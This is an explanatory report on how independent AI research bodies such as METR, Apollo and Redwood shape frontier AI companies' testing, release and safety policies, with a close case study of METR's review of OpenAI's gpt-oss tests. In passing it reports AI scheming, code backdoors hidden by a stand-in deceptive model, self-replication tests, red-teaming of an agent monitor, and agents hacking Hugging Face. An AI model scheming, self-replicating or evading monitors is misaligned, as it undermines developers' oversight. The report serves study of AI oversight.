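# How independent research bodies influence AI companies and industry norms

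## Who the research bodies are and whom they address

A few companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models, known in the industry as frontier models. The companies test these models themselves, decide when to release them, and write much of what the public can read about the dangers. Since the late 2010s, a group of outside organisations has emerged that studies the same models, and increasingly the companies too, in the hope of changing how AI companies build, test and release their systems. None of these organisations can order a company to do anything, so their influence depends on what company staff, officials and the public make of their findings.

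### Research bodies and their neighbours

An independent research body is an organisation outside the AI companies and government that studies AI systems or AI companies and publishes what it finds. A company's own safety team, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, which develops that company's safety tests, may do very similar technical work, often with better access, but it answers to the company's management. A commercial testing firm works for a paying client, who may be the only one to see its report. Safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are government bodies that test advanced AI and advise on it. University groups also publish, but their work follows academic timetables and career incentives. A campaign group starts from a demand, such as that companies stop training larger models, and looks for supporters.

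Real organisations fit these categories loosely, and their independence is a matter of degree. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) was part of an Oxford University institute until it became an independent nonprofit in 2021. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, and it now offers a tool for monitoring AI agents. Epoch AI is a nonprofit but does commissioned research and model evaluations for companies, so nonprofit status alone does not show how independent a body is.

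### Eight organisations

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the body that comes up most often, is a nonprofit that studies the most advanced AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) to understand whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, which *About Apollo* defines as AI systems "covertly pursuing misaligned objectives", that is, secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 model before public release in 2024 and reports that it ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025.

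Redwood Research, another nonprofit, introduced AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. In its best-known experiment, Redwood used GPT-4 as a stand-in for a deceptive model and tested ways of catching the backdoors it hid in code. Redwood also advises Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

Epoch AI collects data on the computing power, chips, data centres and money that go into AI. It also measures what models can do, partly with its own benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Transluce builds open tools for inspecting AI systems. According to its paper *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, developers have used its systems in aligning frontier models such as Claude 4. FAR.AI, also a nonprofit, red-teams frontier models, which means attacking their safeguards to find weaknesses before criminals do. It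 then tries to get companies and governments to adopt the fixes.

The remaining two work mainly on rules and institutions. GovAI writes research and guidance on questions such as how developers should decide whether to deploy a model, and it trains newcomers through fellowships. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes a think tank that wants to make outside auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". AVERI does not conduct audits itself.

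Most of this information comes from the organisations' own websites, which are good evidence of what they set out to do but much weaker evidence of what they achieved. Apollo, for example, has an interest in saying that its findings "shifted the field". The organisations are small. METR had 20 employees in early 2024, and AVERI was raising money for a staff of 14.

### Two company documents

Much of the communication between research bodies and companies concerns two kinds of document. The first is the system card, a report that a company publishes with a new model about its tests, risks and safeguards. It might cover how well the model found security holes in software, whether it deceived its testers, and which requests the company has trained it to refuse. It often includes outside evaluators' results. However, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that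 the cards can give few details of how companies reached their results.

The second is the frontier safety policy, a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy. A company names a threshold in advance, such as the point at which a model could give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable before it continues training or releases the model. METR's *Featured Research* includes a comparison of twelve such policies, whose shared components include capability thresholds, deployment measures, and security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). METR also helped propose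 the idea of these policies.

### Three audiences

METR says its readers are the public, governments and companies. Three narrower groups matter most for a research body that wants to change what companies do.

Company decision-makers are the executives, board members and heads of safety who can postpone a release, restrict who may use a model, pay for stronger safeguards or rewrite the safety policy. They also decide whether outsiders get access. Patricia Paskov, AVERI's director of standards, described to NPR a cycle in which a company tests a model, fixes what it finds and tests again before deciding on release. The company can still change the model in response to a finding that arrives during this cycle. After that, a finding can at best lead to changes in the next model or force the company to correct a product that millions of people may already use.

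Safety institutes can test models themselves, write guidance and advise ministers and legislators. A research body that convinces an institute to use a testing method may reach several of the companies the institute works with. METR partners with the UK institute and belongs to a consortium run by the US standards agency, NIST. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office, which regulates as well as advises. Redwood worked with the UK institute on a sketch of a "safety case" for AI control, a structured argument that a model cannot get around the measures meant to contain it.

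Technical professionals are the researchers and engineers, inside and outside the companies, who build the tests and the monitoring software. They rarely decide whether a model is released, but they have much say over which test to run, how hard to try to draw a dangerous capability out of a model, and what counts as a suspicious action in a log. A better method can spread among them without an executive hearing of it, which is one reason METR publishes its platform for running agent evaluations as open-source software.

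The research bodies reach these audiences through a fairly short list of channels:

- published research, data and forecasts
- private briefings for chosen recipients
- comments on unpublished drafts, and reviews of how a company ran its own tests
- third-party evaluations of models, of safeguards and of incidents
- proposals for company policies and shared standards
- advice to safety institutes, regulators and legislators
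- tools, training and personal contact with technical staff, including people who change employers

### Why companies listen

In autumn 2026, no law required third-party evaluations, according to NPR. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers engage outside evaluators but does not require it. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that the Act's code of practice, a guide to compliance, calls for developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Brundage told Kahn that companies "kind of write their own rules".

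The most obvious reason is expertise. Outside evaluators think of ways to probe a model that its makers have missed, and some know a field such as biology better than the company's staff do. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association, accepts that external evaluators can help confirm that internal tests measure what they should. Few people have this expertise, and the companies want to hire them too. METR's founder, Barnes, explains in *Quick takes* that METR must hire people who might otherwise work for the labs, because it has to assess the labs' increasingly complex safety arguments.

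Companies also want credibility. Kahn points out that customers and governments have to take a company's word for its test results. Outside confirmation helps a firm that sells to large businesses, needs insurance or is preparing to list its shares, and Brundage expects customers, insurers and investors to start asking for it. However, a company seeking credibility can want the evaluator's name more than the findings.

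Research bodies can also give early warning. In 2024, TIME described how METR tested whether a model could copy itself across the internet and survive there. To give the model every chance, the researchers used the best prompts they could find, suitable tools and further training on the necessary steps. If it still came nowhere near success, they could be fairly confident that the released model, and even a slightly stronger one, would fail too. Barnes expected that confidence to shrink as models improved. More recent work looks for weaknesses in the companies' own defences, which a company has good reason to prefer to learn about from researchers it has invited. In a three-week pilot, one METR employee and one Redwood employee tried to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents internally.

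The last reason is staff opinion, for which the evidence is thinner. AVERI has received donations from current and former employees of frontier AI companies, none of them executives, who in Brundage's words "would love to see more accountability". GovAI alumni have gone on to work at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies that compete hard for researchers presumably care what those researchers think of their safety practices. But donors to an auditing institute are a self-selected group, and we can't infer from their gifts how many colleagues agree with them or whether management pays attention.

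### From informal pilots to a demand for evaluators

Beth Barnes left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should be developing tests of dangerous capabilities. Her project began as ARC Evals, inside a safety nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center, and became METR in December 2023. By then it had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, in work published in March 2023.

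Observers called this auditing, and METR objected. It said that nobody should think it had audited either model, and that the exercises were informal pilots or research collaborations that provided no meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered the work, so METR had neither the right nor the duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release. METR's access was also too limited. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the final version, which was better at solving problems in some relevant respects.

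*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for judging that disclaimer. It defines an audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit should also cover how the company uses models internally, protects its information and makes safety decisions. The 2023 pilots fell well short of this definition. The paper also grades assurance from Level 1, limited third-party testing much like what companies already commission, to Level 4, which would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

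Officials, meanwhile, were expecting more than the testers could yet deliver. Two months before the 2024 Seoul summit, METR's policy director, Chris Painter, told TIME: "The evals are not ready." At the summit, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments, according to Open Philanthropy. These included pledges to support outside red-teaming and third-party evaluations, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*.

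METR's list of its assessments has one entry for 2023, three for 2024, eleven for 2025 and seven for 2026 up to late September. The company took part in 19 of the 22. The other three concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Until the autumn of 2025, every entry was a test of one or more models. After that, METR also reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks and tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it. In August 2026, METR and Redwood's chief scientist published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

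That incident and others like it made outside evaluation a political demand. On 29 September 2026, Apollo argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with an employee's access. Anthropic had announced such an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture earlier that month. On the day of Apollo's post, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary document at the White House that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. That phrase could cover anything from a brief review to a full audit as Brundage and his co-authors define it.

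## What counts as influence on a company's practice

A research body influences a company when the company makes a change to its practice that it would not have made, or would have made later, without the research. Practice means what the company does: which tests it runs, when it releases a model, and whom it allows to use it. AI companies take part in most of METR's assessments, which shows that they listen to research bodies but not that they behave differently as a result.

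This definition compares what a company did with what it would have done without the research body, and we can observe only the first. Suppose a company adds a biology test in March, after a research body has recommended it. If the company was going to add the test in March anyway, the recommendation had no influence. If it was going to add the test in September, the recommendation led to testing six months earlier, which matters a good deal if the company releases a model in between. Influence can also be invisible, as when advice persuades a company to keep a safeguard it was about to drop. It can also be harmful, since a company can follow bad advice.

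Scholars of environmental diplomacy have worked on the same problem. Betsill and Corell (2001), in *NGO Influence in International Environmental Negotiations*, proposed that a non-governmental organisation has influence when it intentionally transmits information that alters negotiators' behaviour, and called for more systematic evidence. Andresen and Gulbrandsen later complained that studies had often confused influence with an organisation's access, activities or resources. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI companies, because anyone can count a research body's invitations, reports and employees, but few outsiders know what a company was planning to do.

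### From being read to being credited

People who discuss research bodies often treat five other things as influence: being read, being cited, being consulted, adoption and attribution.

A research body is read when company staff know its work. Most influence starts there, but an engineer can read a report and change nothing. A body is cited when the company mentions its work, for instance in a system card. The citation may acknowledge real influence, or it may lend authority to a decision the company had already made. A body is consulted when the company asks for its views before deciding, though the company may be free to ignore them, as the companies were in METR's 2023 pilots.

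Adoption means that a company does what a research body recommended, whatever the reason. This comes closer to influence because the company has acted, but it may have done so because a customer insisted, a law was coming or a rival had done the same. Attribution is the claim that the company would not have acted, or would have acted later, without the recommendation. The research body, the company or an outside observer can make that claim, and any of them can be wrong.

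Observers often attribute influence based only on the order of events. The article *Should you work at a frontier AI company* suggests that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of summer 2023 "seems to have influenced" OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar policies over the following year. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. This timing is consistent with influence, but also with a common cause, since Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all made safety commitments to the White House in July 2023.

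### METR's review of the gpt-oss tests

One case has enough public documentation to examine in full. On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller sister model, both with weights that anyone can download. A company can't recall such a model or stop people from retraining it. Before the release, OpenAI therefore tested whether a malicious user could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach the "High" level of danger in the Preparedness Framework, in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It concluded that the model did not reach that level.

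Before publishing, OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to check its work. This was a methodology review, in which outsiders check how a company ran its own tests without rerunning them. OpenAI explains in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that such tests need infrastructure and expertise not commonly available outside the major AI companies, so it seemed more productive to have outsiders examine its methods than repeat the tests.

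OpenAI also set the scope. According to METR, recommendations had to concern better ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, or additional evaluations. They had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had to be able to carry them out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

METR's staff read an early draft of OpenAI's paper and other unpublished material, and met OpenAI's researchers. They then made 17 recommendations and marked 6 as highly urgent. Of the 17, seven were about drawing out capabilities, six were about additional evaluations, one was a mitigation, and three were requests for information. The list went to OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group, the internal group that reviewed the testing.

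The two organisations afterwards published different counts of what OpenAI had done with the advice:

| Who counted, and what | Urgent items | All items |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for all three reviewers | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 22 (50%) |
| OpenAI, for METR's items, as METR reports it | no figure | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| METR, for its own items | 5 of 6 (83%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

METR writes that OpenAI indicated in its model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. But OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains only the pooled figures in the table's top row, which are hard to reconcile with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the pooled 22, and its 6 urgent ones from the pooled 12, leaves the other two reviewers with 5 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, which is impossible. The totals depend partly on how the recommendations were counted,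 since OpenAI may have merged overlapping suggestions, or the two organisations may have divided the advice into items differently.

### The missing thresholds and the required edit

The difference between 9 and 8 may come from one item, which the two organisations scored differently. METR had asked for clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and a justification for them. The criteria mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already scored above the human expert baseline in three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, where a model must find what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, so that test seemed to matter a great deal. Without published criteria, outsiders could not tell what OpenAI would conclude if a model beat the experts on that test too.

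OpenAI answered that it reached its judgements through "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them. OpenAI still lists clarifying its criteria among the recommendations it implemented, while METR counts the item as only partially addressed.

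The Preparedness Framework does not close the gap. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of the capability evaluations. When OpenAI announced a year after the review that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in a new model, it relied on test results "in addition to expert assessments".

METR did the review under a non-disclosure agreement that required it to submit its report to OpenAI for review and approval, as it had done with its report on GPT-5. METR says it made one material edit after this review but did not change its conclusions. In its discussion of the request for clear criteria, METR had mentioned differences between the early draft of OpenAI's paper and the published version. OpenAI asked METR to remove this because the company treats the content of pre-release drafts as confidential.

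The edit was small, but it removed a comparison of OpenAI's text before and after the advice, which is the kind of evidence needed to judge influence. The requirement applied to assessors other than METR too. Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 require outside assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish.

### Why neither count measures influence

These figures don't show that METR achieved about half of the changes it wanted, mainly because OpenAI decided beforehand what METR could ask for. Withholding the weights was out of scope, as was any test that needed two months. OpenAI could have adopted all 17 recommendations and still released the model after a few weeks' work. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that evaluation on companies' terms reinforces a narrow purpose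 centred on the developer. If so, a high adoption rate can mean that the company allowed only modest requests.

Some recommendations were also much easier to carry out than others. One urgent recommendation was to spell out what computing power, expertise and data OpenAI assumed an attacker with few resources would have. OpenAI did this in a section of its paper, which helps readers but required no new experiment. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out five of the seven recommendations on drawing out capabilities but only two of the six on additional evaluations.

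*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of changes to their communications with residents. The cities adopted the tested change in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a communication the city already used. If AI companies behave similarly, adoption rates partly measure how easily advice fits into existing work.

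OpenAI might have made some changes even without the reviewers' feedback. It reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA and replaced an outdated virology evaluation with the latest version. A careful testing team could well have done both unprompted, and neither organisation has published what OpenAI was planning before it heard from the reviewers. OpenAI does say that their feedback "led to changes" in the final testing process, which makes some influence likely, since OpenAI knew its own plans. But it said this in a post promoting its outside testing programme, and it did not say which changes it would otherwise have skipped.

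Partial adoption also makes the count less certain. METR had asked for graphs showing how biology and cyber evaluation results improve when the model gets more computation while answering. OpenAI says it added graphs for both fields. METR found them for only one evaluation but still counts the item as implemented. On the criteria for High, METR was stricter than OpenAI. If METR had given half a point for that item, its total would have been exactly 50%.

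The counts can also miss influence. OpenAI's researchers knew that outsiders would read their draft and may have worked more carefully because of it. A list of recommendations would not show this effect, so the number adopted is not a firm upper limit on the reviewers' influence.

The figures are slightly more informative when split by urgency. By METR's count, OpenAI implemented 5 of the 6 urgent items but only 3 of the other 11. We would expect this if OpenAI took the reviewers' priorities seriously, but also if its own researchers had independently noticed the same serious gaps.

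### What better evidence would look like

Most of these doubts come from not knowing what OpenAI intended before the review. A research body could address this by lodging a dated list of its recommendations with a neutral party in advance, stating what full adoption of each would involve. The company would lodge its existing test plan at the same time, before seeing the list. Both documents could stay confidential until the model was released. Readers could then separate the changes the company had already planned from those it made after the advice. The research body could also register what it would have recommended without a 14-day limit, so that readers could see the harder requests left out because of it. Companies might well resist, since this record would show critics exactly what they had declined to do.

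Published reasons for refusals would also help, and the gpt-oss review did fairly well on this. According to METR, OpenAI explained its decision on every recommendation it did not adopt. The model card gives its reasons for refusing all three of the reviewers' urgent recommendations that it turned down. One reviewer wanted to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covered real-world troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a safety signal no other test provided and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release. Readers can weigh that argument, but OpenAI has not published its reasons for refusing the other eight recommendations, which were less urgent, so outsiders can't tell whether it found them mistaken, too expensive or merely inconvenient.

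A comparison with companies that did not receive the advice would be even stronger evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, they told some mayors about research showing that reminder letters to taxpayers work. Those mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters than those whose mayors had not been told. The comparison group showed how many municipalities would have adopted the letters anyway, so the researchers could attribute the difference to the information.

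Only a weaker version of this is feasible with frontier AI, because there are only a handful of companies, they read one another's documents, and they choose whom to listen to. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) records companies' answers to identical questions about their safeguards, including whether they log all internal use of their models and keep the logs for at least 30 days. Suppose a research body privately advised one company to start logging, and someone asked all the companies the same question before and after. If the unadvised companies started logging at the same time, the advice would probably not be the main cause. If only the advised company did, the case for influence would be stronger, although a company that seeks advice may already have been more inclined to act.

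Testimony from staff could fill in what documents leave out. The most useful witnesses would be the people who made the decision; a grateful remark from a company spokesperson is much weaker evidence. Interviewers could ask the decision-makers specific questions, such as when the change first appeared in a plan, who opposed it, and what they had expected to do before the recommendation arrived. Memory is unreliable and employees may be bound by confidentiality, so their accounts are stronger evidence when several people give them separately and dated documents agree.

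### Three hard cases

A company may adopt a practice because of research and later drop it. On the definition used here, the research still had influence during the time the company would not otherwise have followed the practice. For *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to Indian weaving firms nine years after a randomised experiment had changed how they were managed. The plants that originally received help had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Managers leaving and directors lacking time were among the most common reasons for dropping practices. An AI safety practice that depends on one sympathetic executive is presumably just as likely to be dropped if that executive leaves.

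It can be hard to tell whether a company has dropped a practice or moved it. OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside the framework, through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. A research body that had recommended persuasion tests would have to find out whether OpenAI still ran them elsewhere before deciding whether its own influence had ended.

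In the second case, the company adopts only the words. It might add a recommended sentence to its safety policy while its engineers carry on as before. The research has then influenced a document but not, so far, the company's practice. What a company writes and what it does can differ widely. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the US government from 2023 onwards. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 scored zero.

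These scores measure published evidence, so a company that scores zero may still have acted. Security teams in particular have reason to keep their precautions private. A high score does not prove that a commitment had any effect, because the company may have been doing the same thing long before it signed. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report what they did under each commitment, and especially whether the commitment changed what they did. A research body that finds its wording in a company's policy needs the same information before it can claim to have influenced the company's practice as well as the text.

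In the third case, a company acts first and credits the research afterwards. If the decision really came first, the research did not cause it. Both sides still have reason to accept the claim, since it makes the company appear to listen to independent experts and gives the research body a success to show its donors. But publication dates can also hide real influence. A company may change a practice in May because it saw a private draft in April of a report published in June, or because it knew criticism was coming. An assessment of influence should therefore compare the date of the decision with the date the company's staff first learned of the argument, which may be months before publication.

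## Publishing research to inform or to persuade

A published report reaches executives, officials and engineers at once, and the researchers who wrote it can't control who passes it on or which parts they leave out. The researchers therefore have to decide what they want readers to take from it. They inform when they help readers reach their own accurate view, and persuade when they try to move readers to a view the researchers have chosen. A useful test is whether they would be content if a reader fully understood the evidence and still disagreed.

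In practice, informing and persuading are hard to separate, because authors can persuade without writing anything false. They choose what to measure, which finding to put first and which graph to post on social media. Even well-meaning authors may play down a true result because they expect readers to misunderstand it, and that also steers readers. In 2025, METR had to decide whether to play down a result for this reason, and it published an unusually detailed account of its reasoning.

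### METR's choice of headline

METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers, who brought 246 tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?* Tasks took 19% longer with AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. But the developers believed the tools had made them faster.

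The result was awkward for METR because readers might conclude that AI tools were useless. METR had recently published research showing that AI systems could complete tasks that take people one to two hours, and many of its researchers worried that humanity was unprepared for what was coming. It therefore considered two ways to present the finding, "AI Slows Down Developers" and "Developers Overestimate Speedup".

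The evidence that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed was stronger than the evidence that AI slowed them down. The confidence interval for the slowdown came close to zero, but all of it was far from the speedup the developers had predicted. METR also expected people to misjudge their speedup in other settings, but suspected that the slowdown might not hold for other ways of working or for future models.

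METR put the slowdown in the headline anyway. It was confident that it had measured a real effect in this group, and felt that "overestimate" alone understated it. Its staff also considered that they might be overrating AI's abilities, in which case playing down the slowdown would pass their mistake on to readers. They saw the tension with METR's earlier research as another reason to state the result clearly. The only account of this discussion is METR's own, but the headline is public, and it gave an argument to people who disagreed with METR's staff.

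METR expected many people to see only the paper's main graph, and to invent a takeaway if its title didn't give one. It therefore started from "AI Slows Down Developers" rather than the paper's neutral title, "Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity". It then added context to the graph's title and subtitle, including the developers' experience, the size and complexity of their projects, and the number of developers and tasks. METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full paper. If it didn't write short summaries, people who know less about the work would write them, probably with less care.

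METR had learned from an earlier disappointment to put context where people would see it. Many readers had taken its paper on time horizons, which tracks the length of task that AI systems can complete, as a claim about all tasks. METR had meant only software tasks that a computer can score automatically. The paper discussed this limit at length, which protects METR from the charge of overclaiming but does little for the many people who never open the paper. METR later wished it had been clearer in places such as the accompanying blog post.

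People still generalised from the study despite its careful title. IBM wrote that "coding assistants might actually slow developers down", although it went on to describe the 16 participants. The programmer Simon Willison thought the study mainly showed how long it takes to learn the tools. In a reply that Willison published on his blog, co-author Nate Rush said that earlier studies had found speedups among developers with similar or less experience of their tools.

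### Why the 19% figure is out of date

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. For these 10, METR estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 newcomers, the estimate is 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero effect.

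The experiment also had trouble recruiting developers, because some refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. The missing developers and tasks were likely to be those where AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. It thinks the tools of late 2025 likely made open-source developers faster, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

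In a survey published in May 2026, METR (2026) asked people to estimate the effect themselves. They reported that AI tools had multiplied their speed by a median of 3, and the value of their work by 1.4 to 2. METR treats these answers cautiously, partly because its own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group. It suspects its staff were thinking of the gap between perceived and actual speedup in the 2025 trial. That trial remains a good reason to distrust such self-reports, but it did not measure the effect of today's tools.

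Like the original finding, the February update was misrepresented, this time by the other side of the debate. Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that people were soon posting that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. This was the more favourable of two estimates, both of which METR itself considered unreliable.

### Vague words and stated doubt

METR worried about readers who drop the caveats. Authors can also distort a finding by describing it vaguely. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2025), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, tested whether experts do this on purpose. In their first experiment, 500 people told strangers the chance of drawing a red ball from a box. In the main version, a sender could give a number, such as 66%, or a phrase, such as "it is probable". Some senders were paid to inform, earning more if the receiver's guess was accurate. Others were paid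 to persuade, some earning more if the guess was high and some if it was low. Senders paid to inform chose words 14% of the time, and those paid to persuade did so 25 percentage points more often.

The second experiment was closer to the work of a research body. The economists asked 145 social scientists, most of whom were professors or on track to become professors, to describe the results of real policy studies to 66 policymakers. They told some to give the policymaker the best understanding of the data, and the rest to imagine they wanted a grant or the policymaker's attention. They paid the second group according to how large the policymaker thought the effect was. The first group chose words 13% of the time, and the second group was 29 percentage points more likely to choose them.

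The persuaders exaggerated much more in words than in numbers. Compared with the researchers paid for accuracy, they gave numbers that were 13% larger, but their words corresponded to effects 49% larger. They wrote "small" or "modest" less often and "considerable" or "substantial" more often. Thaler and colleagues think vague words appeal to senders because they can defend using them. Someone who knows the true chance is 57% would be lying if they said 66%, but can call the event "probable" with little guilt. In support of this, senders who had to choose between exact numbers and ranges such as "between 55 and 65 percent" also chose ranges more often when they had a reason to persuade.

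Policymakers matched with a researcher who was trying to persuade estimated effects 22% larger than policymakers matched with one who was trying to inform. In the experiment with the balls, half the receivers knew how their sender was paid but still corrected for it too little. So knowing that an author has an interest in the conclusion may protect readers less than they think.

Thaler and colleagues stress that their experiments don't show how often researchers distort their findings in real life. Even among researchers paid to persuade, about three-quarters gave a number no more than 10% above the truth. These senders were also anonymous and wrote to each receiver once, whereas a research body has a reputation to lose. Still, the result suggests that it is useful to ask what number is meant when a safety report calls a risk "low" or a model's help to an attacker "significant". Readers can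 still misinterpret an exact number, as they did when they applied METR's 19% to developers and tools that METR had never tested.

Authors who state their doubts openly may receive less attention. *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion* (Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to score the uncertainty of more than two million tweets about research. When a user's tweet was one standard deviation more uncertain than usual for that user, it received about 4% fewer retweets. Users whose tweets were one standard deviation more uncertain on average received about 10% fewer. Because these are only correlations, the researchers also showed 292 people either a confident or a hesitant version of the same ten findings. People were somewhat less willing to share the hesitant versions, and trusted them less.

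This is a real but small disadvantage for a research body that wants a wide audience, and retweets are a poor measure of influence on AI companies. The head of a company's safety team will probably read a relevant METR report whether or not it is widely shared. Some of the confident versions in the experiment also made stronger claims than any careful scientist would, such as that a study "unequivocally demonstrates" the benefit of a probiotic.

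Other research suggests that admitting doubt can even increase trust. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, college students who read news articles about cancer research trusted scientists more when the scientists acknowledged the limits of their own findings, and considered them no less expert. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* reports experiments in the United Kingdom that found little sign that people used stated uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss facts that clashed with their opinions. But *Communicating scientific uncertainties* (2026) describes the evidence as inconclusive.

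The way researchers express uncertainty seems to affect how much trust they lose. Stavrova and colleagues review earlier experiments in which the loss was small and came mostly from hedging words such as "might", not from numerical ranges. Thaler and colleagues found that ranges can also hide a slant, but the senders in their study chose the ranges themselves. An author who calculates a confidence interval by a published method has much less room to slant it.

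### Scorecards and pressure through comparison

A scorecard can put pressure on a company even if the company learns nothing new from it, because customers, journalists and job applicants can compare the company with its rivals and ask why it did worse. The best-known example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition. Much of its influence presumably comes from the embarrassment of a public F, even if that isn't the purpose. When the first edition appeared in 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety*.

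For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. It works mostly from public material, unlike research bodies that write a confidential version of a public report for the company. It also sent the companies 35 questions, and five companies answered. The evidence covers 37 indicators in six domains, from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

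| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score (A = 4.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The companies did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest grade there, a D+.

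It is hard to find a company that changed a practice because of these grades. The Future of Life Institute lists improvements at six of the nine companies but does not credit any of them to the Index. Meta looks like the best candidate, since it rose from sixth place to fourth and published a more detailed safety framework. But its grade rose only from D to D+, while xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which had also held a D, all fell. The institute itself mentions approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union as another likely reason for the new frameworks.

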